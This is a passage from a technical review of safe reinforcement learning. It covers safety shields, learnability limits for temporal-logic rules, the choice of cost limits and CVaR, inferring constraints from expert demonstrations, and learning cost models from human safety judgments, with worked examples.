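Here τ is the time left before the deadline and D is the distance to the charger. The charger moves at a speed of at most v, the drone's own top speed is u, and wind or other disturbances can slow the drone by at most w. The shield corrects the drone's course as needed to keep b from falling below zero.

With u = 12, v = 2 and w = 2 metres per second, and 30 seconds left, the shield lets the drone be up to 240 metres away. At worst, under these bounds, the drone gains 8 metres on the vehicle each second and arrives just on time. If the wind can slow it by 5 metres per second instead of 2, it may gain only 5 metres each second and arrive 18 seconds late. Yüksel and colleagues call their learning method model-free because the agent needs no model to improve its reward, but the shield needs all these bounds. The shield also assumes that the drone can move in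 any direction at once. They have tested the method only in simulation.

A designer who lacks such bounds can try to estimate the model from data. The simplest way is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compared this with a more cautious method, which calculates a range for each probability and assumes that an adversary picks the worst value in it. Their shield permits exactly those policies that keep the risk of a violation within the limit whatever the adversary picks.

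The experiments compared a shield based on observed frequencies with a cautious shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The frequency-based shield often earned a high reward but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The cautious shield met the required level throughout but earned less reward when data were scarce. With very few samples, it could not run in some tasks because the ranges were so wide that no policy qualified. As the number of samples increased, its reward approached that of a shield with the true model. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the measured safety levels are rough.

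The cautious method still needs some prior knowledge. If an event has never occurred in the data, the range for its probability starts at zero, but its upper end always stays above zero. After 1,000 tries without the event, the range extends to about 0.37% per try, and a hazard with that probability would have a 97.5% chance of occurring in the next 1,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that no possible transition is rarer than a stated minimum. Under the second option, the designer must promise that nothing rarer than, say, one in a thousand can happen, which is a claim about hazards nobody has seen. The researchers also sample from a simulator, where dangerous actions do no harm.

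Scarbro and Mangal estimate the detector's errors but assume that the dynamics are known, while Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the dynamics but assume that the labels are correct. A robot on a real ward has to deal with both unknown dynamics and detector errors, and neither guarantee covers that combination.

### Why data cannot establish "always"

For most rules in temporal logic, nobody can say how much experience an agent would need to learn to satisfy the rule if it knew nothing about its environment in advance. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved this in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* for a standard guarantee called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). An algorithm with a PAC guarantee has a probability of at least 1 − δ of finding a policy whose probability of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of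 steps it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

The theorem states that a PAC guarantee is possible if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "The valve stays shut for the first 100 steps" is finitary. "The robot never enters an occupied cell" is not, because the robot might enter one at any later time.

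The proof compares two environments, each with a robot in a room with two buttons. In the first, each press of the left button has a small probability p of opening a door to a safe room, where the robot then stays forever, and each press of the right button has the same probability of dropping it into a pit. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons' effects are swapped. The rule is never to fall into the pit, and a robot that knew which button was safe could obey it with certainty.

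Until something happens, the robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it can only guess. The probability that nothing happens in N presses is (1 − p)^N. It follows that the robot needs at least

$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. With δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 presses if p is one in a thousand, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number of steps a designer settles on, some value of p makes it too small. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a problem of this kind, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

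No robot runs for ever, and a rule that covers only its working life is finitary, so the theorem does not apply to it. Such a rule may still need a lot of data. Over a life of a million steps, a hazard with a probability of one in a million per step has a 63% chance of occurring. By the same calculation, the robot would need over two lifetimes of experience to learn which button to avoid.

There are other ways around the theorem. It does not apply to a designer who already has a sound model, as with the water tank. A minimum transition probability is also enough for a PAC guarantee. An algorithm can instead report how far its policy might be from the best, although that gap may be the largest possible. A designer can also change what the formula means, for example by giving less weight to the distant future.

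Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, prove a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Their algorithm works in stages. At stage k it assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k, and each stage tightens the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure. Eventually the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. They prove that, with probability 1, the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. In their tests this happened quickly, but the stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so a user can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

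### The same average with different risks

Even with correct labels and a good model, the designer has to set a limit. A limit of 25 on the average cost per episode allows a cost of 25 in every episode, but it also allows a cost of 0 in 97.5% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot in the second case is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40.

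| Measure | Always 25 | 500 in 5% of episodes | 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of episodes above 25 | 0% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 | 500 |
| Average of the worst 2.5% of episodes | 25 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Worst episode | 25 | 500 | 1,000 |

All three satisfy a limit on the average, but only the first satisfies a limit of 25 on each episode. A limit on probability, such as "at most 3% of episodes may exceed 25", allows the third but not the second, even though the third has worse disasters. Such a limit restricts how often the cost exceeds a threshold, not by how much.

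The average over the worst share of episodes is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). If Z is the cost of an episode and α the share, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_c\Big\{c+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-c,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The formula contains only an ordinary average, so a learning algorithm can estimate it from episodes and adjust c along with the policy. CVaR accounts for how bad the worst episodes are, but the designer must choose α as well as the limit. With α = 5%, the second and third patterns have the same CVaR, and they differ only when α is smaller.

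A small α also makes the estimate less reliable, because it depends on a few rare episodes. With 15 episodes per test, 46% of tests of the second pattern would record no cost, as would 68% of tests of the third. A limit on the average has the same problem, because the measured average in those tests is also zero.

If one bad episode can injure someone, a limit on each episode or on the worst fraction of episodes is easier to justify than a limit on the average across episodes. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that change from step to step, as a speed limit does during a drive.

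### Choosing the horizon

A limit also depends on the period it covers. A cost of 25 in 1,000 steps means 2.5% of steps are unsafe, which would be 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift. A 1% risk of a violation per episode becomes a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 independent episodes.

Discounting can hide late violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, of a collision at the start. A robot that is certain to collide at step 500 and incurs no other cost therefore stays below a threshold of 0.01 on expected discounted cost.

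Shields also need a horizon. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the danger from an overly risky action shows up within a fixed number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time, because it will soon hit the obstacle, but an infection that a robot spreads between wards may take days to appear. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising the number of steps until the shield reaches the desired safety probability, but this requires a reliable way to measure that probability.

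The designer must then decide how to divide the permitted risk over the horizon. Splitting a total of 0.01 equally over 1,000 steps leaves 0.00001 for each, so the shield blocks a slightly riskier action even if the rest of the episode is safe. Goodall and Belardinelli find this too cautious. They instead carry unused risk forward and subtract only the risk of a violation at the current step. They compared their method with ProbShield, a shield that divides the risk among the possible next states. In theory, ProbShield still allows the agent to achieve the best reward possible under the overall limit, but it makes the agent's choice at each step much more complicated. In a grid world with a required safety probability of 0.99, their method earned a reward of about 26 and ProbShield about 19, with measured safety probabilities of 0.997 and 0.985, respectively.

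### Who can justify the number?

Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25 in their Safety Gym experiments. This limit is for comparing algorithms and does not indicate how much harm people would accept.

Comparing algorithms at a single cost limit can also be misleading. Suppose algorithm A earns a reward of 20 with a cost of 27, and algorithm B earns 12 with a cost of 20. B is better under a limit of 25, which A violates, but A is better under a limit of 30. The limit also affects how much reward an agent can earn. The delivery robot's best attainable reward rises from 7.33 at a limit of 0.01 to 8.67 at 0.02 and 10 at 0.03, and loosening the limit further does not increase it.

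In other tasks, changing the limit may have little effect. In Goodall and Belardinelli's bridge-crossing task, the limit allowed a 5% risk of a violation, but their method had no violations in the final measurements and still earned the full reward. A stricter limit might not have reduced the reward. But it takes more evidence to show that a stricter limit is met. By the calculation used above, it takes about 370 tries without a violation to show that a risk is below 1%, and about 3,700 to show that it is below 0.1%.

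An engineer can calculate these trade-offs but has no special authority to choose among them. The Lagrange multiplier can make the choice easier to discuss. At a threshold of 0.01, the delivery robot's multiplier is about 133 units of reward per collision. If a unit is worth £1, the company gives up £133 for each collision it avoids. An owner who thinks a collision does £1,000 of damage can see that the threshold is too loose, without having to judge whether 0.01 itself is sensible. This works only if somebody can put a price on the harm, which the managers of the cooling plants found very hard even for small violations.

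The number of collisions a threshold allows also depends on the size of the fleet. A threshold of 0.01 per trip allows one robot making 50 trips a day an average of one collision every two days, and allows a fleet of 100 robots 50 a day. The company that sets the threshold gains from faster trips, but the people on the pavement bear most of the risk, so they or a regulator acting for them have a claim to be consulted.

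Designers must also decide which violations count towards the limit. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which excludes unavoidable violations that others cause. If a cyclist swerves into a robot that could not have avoided the collision, the recorded cost is zero. Excluding such collisions may be a fair way to assign blame, but a limit on the recorded cost then no longer limits the number of people who get hurt.

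## Inferring constraints from demonstrations

People often obey rules that nobody has written down. An experienced courier may never drive past the primary school when school lets out, even though that route is the quickest, and may not think to mention it. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) tries to infer such rules from records of what experts do.

The records alone are not enough to identify the constraint, because a courier might avoid a road for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that many combinations of reward and constraint would produce the same behaviour. Most methods therefore take the reward as given (for instance, that couriers want short journeys) and infer only the constraint. They usually start with a constraint that forbids nothing and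 train an agent to maximise the reward under it. Then they forbid some of what the agent does and the experts don't, and train the agent again. They repeat this until the agent behaves like the experts.

### Forbidding what experts conspicuously avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that an expert picks better options more often, but not always. If chance plays no part in the environment, the probability of a trajectory ξ (the states and actions of one attempt) is

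$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{R(\xi')},$$

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's return and the sum covers every trajectory that the constraint permits. Forbidding some trajectories makes Z smaller, so each of the others becomes more likely.

Suppose couriers can drive past the school for a return of −4, take the main road for −5 or make a detour for −6. The company has records of ten trips, all on the main road. The table gives the probability of each route under three possible constraints.

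| | Return | Nothing forbidden | School route forbidden | School route and detour forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School route | −4 | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | −5 | 0.245 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Detour | −6 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0 |
| All ten trips on the main road | | 0.00000077 | 0.044 | 1 |

If no route were forbidden, couriers should drive past the school on about two trips in three, so it is very unlikely that none of the ten recorded trips would pass it. The records are about 57,000 times as likely if the school route is forbidden. They are another 23 times as likely if the detour is forbidden too, but couriers may avoid the detour simply because it is the slowest route.

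The same calculation works for any candidate constraint. If an unconstrained agent would break the constraint with probability q, and none of the N demonstrations breaks it, then adding it multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1-q}\Big)^{N}.$$

The most likely constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained agent would break most often and that no demonstration breaks. The school route has a q of 0.665, while the detour alone has a q of 0.09 and therefore a factor of only 2.6. A single recorded trip past the school would rule out the school-route constraint, however many other couriers avoided the road.

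Scobee and Sastry's algorithm forbids single states, single actions or features (properties such as "drives on grass") rather than whole routes. It calculates how often an unconstrained agent would run into each candidate, adds the best one and recalculates. Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally hard, but two constraints chosen one at a time are guaranteed to cover at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would cover. The guaranteed share never falls below about 63%, however many constraints the algorithm adds.

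### When to stop adding constraints

Without some limit, the most likely constraint is always the one that forbids everything the experts did not do. The agent could then only copy them. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when another would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the courier example, this divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of the main road. It falls from 1.41 to 0.31 when the algorithm forbids the school route, and from 0.31 to 0 when it forbids the detour.

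The algorithm would forbid only the school route with a stopping threshold of 0.5, but it would also forbid the detour with a threshold of 0.1, the value that worked best in Scobee and Sastry's own tests. A thousand trips would lead to the same decisions as ten, as long as every trip uses the main road.

Couriers may avoid the detour because it is forbidden or because it is unattractive, and telling which depends on how consistently they choose the better option. Under the probabilities in the table, if only the school route were forbidden, ten trips without a detour would happen 4.4% of the time, which is fair evidence of a second rule. If each point of return mattered three times as much to the couriers, they would make the detour on fewer than 5% of trips even with no rule against it, and ten trips without one would happen 62% of the time. Scobee and Sastry assume that the scale of the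 reward already reflects how consistent the experts are, so a designer who gets the scale wrong will infer the wrong constraints.

They tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid in which an agent had to take a short path from one corner to another. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints of all three kinds and added no false ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low stopping threshold, its predictions matched the records closely, but many of the constraints it added were false.

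In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide. The reward came from earlier walks through the empty room. The algorithm correctly placed an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, though the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. Lowering the stopping threshold might have found the missing squares but would probably have added more false ones.

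### Learning the constraint with a neural network

Checking every state and action is impossible when a robot has dozens of continuous joint readings. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of forbidden states with a neural network ζ that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score ζ(τ) is the product of the numbers for all its steps. Training adjusts the network in the direction

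$$\underset{\text{experts}}{\text{average}}\;\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\;-\;\underset{\text{agent}}{\text{average}}\;\nabla\log\zeta(\tau).$$

The first term raises the scores of what the experts do, and the second lowers the scores of what the agent does. The two terms cancel for behaviour that is equally common in both. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The agent then retrains by a Lagrangian method, with 1 − ζ as its cost and a threshold close to zero, and the procedure repeats.

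In two tests, simulated robots called HalfCheetah and Ant earned reward for the distance they covered. Moving backwards was easier, but the experts never went more than 3 units behind the start. Agents trained with the learned constraint matched the experts' performance. A method adapted from imitation learning also matched it, but a method that trained a plain classifier to tell experts from unconstrained agents did much worse.

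The researchers then gave the constraints learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple point that earned reward for circling and an Ant with two legs disabled. Agents committed no violations with any of the three methods' constraints, so counting violations alone would not have distinguished the methods. Only the agents with Anwar and colleagues' constraint did as well as an expert. Agents with the other two methods' constraints earned less than an agent that ignored the rule, so those constraints probably forbade far too much.

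### Allowing for uncertainty about the constraint

A network that outputs 0.8 for some action may have been trained on many similar demonstrations or hardly any. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a variational method that learns a Beta distribution over this number instead of a single value. A Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, while one with parameters 0.8 and 0.2 has the same average but a standard deviation of about 0.28. The method draws values from the distribution and requires the agent to satisfy the constraint for every value drawn, so the agent is more cautious where the demonstrations leave more doubt.

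Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark, because earlier studies had each designed their own tests. It has five simulated robots that must not go past a certain position, and two motorway tasks, one in which a car must stay below 40 metres per second and one in which it must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The table gives the percentage of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the true constraint. "Maximum entropy" is Anwar and colleagues' method, and "adversarial" is the one adapted from imitation learning.

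| Task | Adversarial | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, the variational method broke the constraint in 23% of runs, the adversarial method in 25% and the maximum-entropy method in 42%. The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but it drove badly there. In the speed task, its average reward before any violation was about −19, while the other three methods scored between −1 and 1.

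These violation rates are high, given that each constraint limits only one quantity. Even the better methods broke the motorway limits in roughly a quarter to a third of runs. Requiring the car to learn both limits at once left the violation rates about the same but greatly reduced the reward.

Liu and colleagues tested flawed demonstrations by adding random actions to the HalfCheetah expert, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its trajectories contained a violation. Agents then broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method did best, but its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

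### Judging steps instead of whole trajectories

The neural methods are very strict because they multiply the scores of every step. If an agent takes 1,000 steps with a score of 0.99 each, the product is about 0.00004, so the trajectory counts as almost certainly forbidden. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that this can make agents too conservative. They also describe the opposite danger, that a large reward can lead the agent through states whose scores are around 0.5.

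Their algorithm, SafeQIL, judges each step separately. A network estimates the probability p that a state resembles the demonstrated ones, and the agent receives

$$p\,r_{\text{task}}+(1-p)\,r_{\text{safe}},$$

where the safety reward is zero or negative. If p is 0.3, the task reward is 2 and the safety reward is −5, the agent receives −2.9. From these rewards it learns the long-term value of each action. If it overrates an action in an unfamiliar state, training pulls the estimate down towards a limit taken from the most similar demonstrated state. Actions that lead back to familiar states still have higher values than those that lead further away, so the agent can learn to recover from a doubtful step.

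Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL compares favourably with existing methods on benchmark tasks with increasingly complex constraints. However, it produces a cautious agent without trying to recover the constraint as a separate rule that somebody could inspect or give to another robot. It also treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, which can be wrong if the experts never had a reason to go there.

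### Demonstrations with unknown rewards

All these methods require knowledge of what the experts were trying to achieve. That is reasonable for a robot rewarded for distance, but a thousand drivers have different destinations and preferred speeds. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that drops this requirement. It assumes that the drivers share constraints and that each cost is a weighted sum of features the designer has chosen, such as speeding or driving too close. The weights and thresholds are unknown.

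CoCoRL describes each driver by the average discounted total of every feature, written f(π). If k drivers are safe, any policy whose averages are a mixture of theirs is safe too. For a cost with weights w and threshold d,

$$w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i f(\pi_i)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,\big(w\cdot f(\pi_i)\big)\le d,$$

because the mixing shares α are never negative and add up to 1. This holds whatever w and d are, so the method never has to find them.

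For example, driver A averages 2 minutes of speeding and 8 close passes a week, driver B averages 6 minutes and 2 passes, and driver C does neither. On a graph these three points form a triangle, and any policy inside it, such as one with 3 minutes and 3 passes, is safe. A policy with 5 minutes and 6 passes lies outside. It may also be safe, but some constraint that all three drivers obey would forbid it. The triangle is therefore the largest set of safe policies that the demonstrations can justify without further assumptions.

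It can also exclude policies that are obviously fine. A policy of never speeding and making one close pass a week does better than driver A on both counts but lies outside the triangle, because CoCoRL does not assume that fewer close passes are safer. Demonstrations from more varied drivers would enlarge the set.

The agent then looks for the policy in the safe set that earns the most reward on its own task. Lindner and colleagues tested this on a simulated crossroads, using artificial drivers with various preferences about speed and direction. In one test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns, and the agent had to go straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive during the demonstrations and aggressive afterwards. CoCoRL's policies were safe in both, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high reward. When the safe set was small, the optimiser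 sometimes found no policy in it, so the car stopped before the junction as a fallback.

The guarantee has three limits. First, it concerns average cost, so like any limit on an average, it permits some very bad trips. Second, it assumes accurate feature averages. Under Lindner and colleagues' bound, about 38,000 trips per driver would be enough to keep every cost within 0.1 of its threshold with 95% probability, given 200 drivers, eight features, three constraints and a discount factor of 0.9. Fewer may be enough in practice. Third, the designer still has to choose the features. If none of them records a blocked wheelchair ramp, a policy can match a careful driver's averages and still block the ramp every day.

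### Is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning enough?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is an older method that infers a reward function from demonstrations. A Lagrangian method turns a constraint into a penalty on the reward, which raises the question of why inferring constraints needs a separate method.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) can often be reduced to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Most ICRL methods search over a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy, where the agent's reward is the known task reward r minus λc. If the search already includes every positive multiple of c, then it includes λc as a cost function, and λ can be dropped. For example, a cost of 1 per collision with a multiplier of 133 has the same effect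 as a cost of 133 with a multiplier of 1. Without λ, the problem is ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

They compared the two approaches on Liu and colleagues' five robot tasks, with five training runs each. Their basic IRL method earned about as much reward as the maximum-entropy method and broke the constraints less often on most measures. An improved version earned significantly more reward on all four summary measures and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement came from penalising the learned cost on the experts' trajectories instead of cutting it off at fixed limits.

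The comparison is imperfect because Hugessen and colleagues trained their agents with a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one in the benchmark, and their results varied a lot between runs. They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, not that it is always better.

Lindner and colleagues take a much less favourable view of IRL, and the delivery robot from the first section illustrates why. An expert who keeps to the robot's threshold takes the fast route on one trip in three. The break-even penalty of about 133 per collision makes this behaviour optimal, but it also makes it optimal to take the fast route on every trip, which violates the threshold. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems, every reward that IRL could infer also makes some unsafe behaviour optimal.

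A second problem appears when the task changes. Suppose the robot delivers urgent parcels, so the fast route earns 20 instead of 10, still with a 0.03 risk of collision. Under the same threshold, an expert still takes it on one trip in three, but the collision penalty that makes the routes equally valuable is now about 467. With the old penalty of 133, the fast route is worth 16 and the slow route 6, so the robot always takes the fast route. One threshold works for both tasks, but no single penalty does. In Lindner and colleagues' grid-world tests, none of the IRL methods learned safe policies, including one that was given the experts' rewards. In the driving tests, the IRL agents usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

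Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off through theoretical analysis. Adding a correction to the reward takes fewer samples than inferring a constraint, but the correction may not keep the agent safe in a new environment. Transferring a constraint can largely avoid this problem.

Hugessen and colleagues answer this by proposing to learn the cost function by IRL and then use it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. In the parcel example, the learned cost is 133 per collision and the expert's average is 1.33 per trip. With 1.33 as the threshold for urgent parcels, the multiplier would rise to 3.5 and the robot would again drive fast on one trip in three. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. IRL may be a good way to learn the cost function, but reusing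 the result as a fixed penalty is unsafe. Hugessen and colleagues' main experiments did not test this kind of transfer.

### What demonstrations cannot reveal

Even a perfect algorithm cannot recover a rule that did not affect the demonstrations. If no courier ever wants to drive through the park, their trips look the same whether or not the park is forbidden. This explains the missing diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid. The gap is harmless as long as the agent has the same goals as the experts. But if the company later adds a depot on the far side of the park, the shortest route to it may go through the park, and the learned constraint will allow it.

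A wrong reward creates the opposite error, where the algorithm infers a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose the main road has a good café, which raises its return for couriers from −5 to −2, but the company doesn't know this. Even with no rule, couriers would use the main road on 87% of trips, and all of ten trips would use it 24% of the time. After seeing ten such trips, an algorithm that uses the company's −5 would still conclude, by a factor of 57,000, that the school route is forbidden. More records would make it more confident in this wrong conclusion. Asking people to compare trajectories can help distinguish a preference from a rule.

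Experts may also avoid something because they cannot do it. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count such physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. A car with a more powerful engine should still obey the first limit but can ignore the second, and nothing in the demonstrations distinguishes the two limits.

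### States from which failure is unavoidable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic obstacle to transfer. It distinguishes the *failure set*, which contains the states where something has already gone wrong, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains every state from which failure is unavoidable. A car touching a tree is in the failure set. A car one metre away, moving towards the tree at 20 metres per second, is only in the tube, because the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

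An expert who never hits trees also never enters the tube, since entering it would mean hitting a tree later. The best policy that avoids the failure set is therefore also the best policy that avoids the tube. Safe demonstrations are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which set the expert was avoiding. Qadri and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, a standard form of constraint inference recovers exactly the tube. These conditions include perfect optimisation and a perfect classifier, so constraints learned from limited data may contain other errors.

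The tube is useful as long as the vehicle stays the same. Its complement is the safe region that a shield calculates from a model, and demonstrations provide an estimate of that region without a model. The agent also gets an earlier warning from the tube than from the tree's position alone.

But the tube depends on the vehicle. A car that travels at speed v and can brake at a rate b needs a distance of

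$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres. A lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If neither can steer round the tree, demonstrations in the car lead to the rule "never be within 25 metres of the tree at this speed", with corresponding distances at other speeds.

The harm to the lorry depends on how its designer uses the rule. A filter that checks only whether the present state is forbidden would allow the lorry to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 30 metres from the tree. Even with full braking, it would then hit the tree at about 13 metres per second. An agent that plans ahead and never enters the forbidden states would be safe, because those states include every collision, and it would learn to start braking at 50 metres. A rule learned from the lorry is safe for the car but needlessly restrictive, since it forbids travelling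 at 20 metres per second anywhere between 25 and 50 metres from the tree.

This helps explain why some earlier transfers worked. Anwar and colleagues moved a limit on position from one robot to another and, for that test, gave the network only the robot's coordinates, so the learned constraint could not depend on speed. In Lindner and colleagues' tests, the features included crashing and leaving the road, which mean the same thing whether the other drivers are defensive or aggressive. Success in these cases doesn't show that a constraint will transfer when stopping distance or momentum matters.

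### Planted constraints and artificial experts

In almost all the tests above, researchers choose a constraint, train an artificial expert to obey it, hide the constraint from the learning algorithm and check whether the algorithm finds it. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers use this method because nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers obey, so they could not check an algorithm's answer against them. Their motorway tasks use recordings of real traffic for the surrounding cars, but the expert driver is a trained agent.

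This method is sound for comparing algorithms, but it makes the problem easier in several ways. Researchers pick constraints that affect the agent's behaviour. Liu and colleagues, for example, set limits that an unconstrained agent would break to earn more reward, which is when constraint inference works best. The algorithm also receives the same reward function that the expert maximised. And when the researchers collect demonstrations, the simulator removes every trajectory that breaks the true constraint, which requires already having that constraint.

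Human records contain more violations. In the traffic recordings described earlier, German drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time. A single such case is enough to prevent Scobee and Sastry's original method from learning a safe distance. They did test the method on human behaviour, using 16 volunteers, but the obstacle was in plain view and everybody walked around it.

Hugessen and colleagues suggest using constraint inference where a learning agent is to replace an existing controller, for example in a power network. The old controller may be inefficient, but its records show safe operation, and the new agent could learn the safety rules from them. This could go wrong in a case like the cooling plants, where the learning agent saved energy partly by making the water in the cooling towers colder than the old controller ever would have. Because colder water saves energy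 and the old controller never used it, an algorithm that inferred constraints from that controller's records would probably treat it as forbidden, even if the controller had just never tried it. Somebody who knows the plant would have to judge whether the colder setting is safe.

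## Learning constraints from human judgments

A person who judges whether the colder water is safe adds information that the old controller's records do not contain. Several methods collect such judgments, which people find easier to give than a complete list of constraints. People judge how safe an agent's behaviour was, and a program learns a *cost model* from their answers. This model, usually a neural network, replaces a hand-written cost function.

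### Labels and comparisons

A person can label one piece of behaviour as safe or unsafe, or compare two and say which was more harmful. If C is the learned cost, the usual formula for a label is

$$P(\text{a rater calls } x \text{ unsafe})=\sigma(C(x)),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A cost of 0 means a 50% chance that a rater calls the behaviour unsafe, a cost of 2 means 88%, and a cost of −2 means 12%.

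For comparisons, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(\text{a rater calls } x \text{ more harmful than } y)=\sigma\big(C(x)-C(y)\big).$$

Suppose a hospital robot passes one patient at 30 centimetres, with a cost of 2, and another at a metre, with a cost of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that 82% of raters will call the closer pass more harmful. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' answers as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of each answer's probability. This value is 0.20 if a rater picks the closer pass and 1.70 if the rater picks the other, so a surprising answer changes the network more.

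Costs of 12 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference between them matters. Comparisons can therefore be used to rank behaviour from safest to most harmful, but not to find where "unsafe" begins. Labels can be used to find that threshold, which is a reason to collect both.

### Which step was to blame?

Labelling every step of a robot's trip is tedious. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces RLSF, a method in which the rater labels a whole trajectory or a segment of one. The label is "unsafe" if any step was unsafe. RLSF must then infer which of perhaps 500 steps made it unsafe.

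In principle, RLSF could multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, but such long products shrink towards zero, as they do in constraint inference, and training on them becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues use a cruder method that works better. They give every step the label of its trajectory and train an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's unsafe score for a state approaches

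$$\frac{\text{appearances in unsafe trajectories}}{\text{all appearances}}.$$

If a safe state appears once in each of 40 trajectories and 10 of those trajectories are labelled unsafe, the state scores 0.25. An unsafe state scores 1, because every trajectory that contains it is unsafe. RLSF gives a state a cost of 1 if its score is above 0.5 and a cost of 0 otherwise, so it classifies both states correctly.

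A classifier trained on labeled trajectory segments mistakes a safe state for an unsafe one when unsafe states usually follow it. If a safe doorway leads to a slippery floor and 30 of the 40 trajectories through it end in a slip, the doorway scores 0.75 and the robot learns to avoid it. Shorter segments reduce this error but require more labels. In theory, if the labels are correct and cover every state, the ideal classifier may flag safe states but never misses an unsafe one, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within the limit on the true cost. A neural network trained on limited data has no such guarantee.

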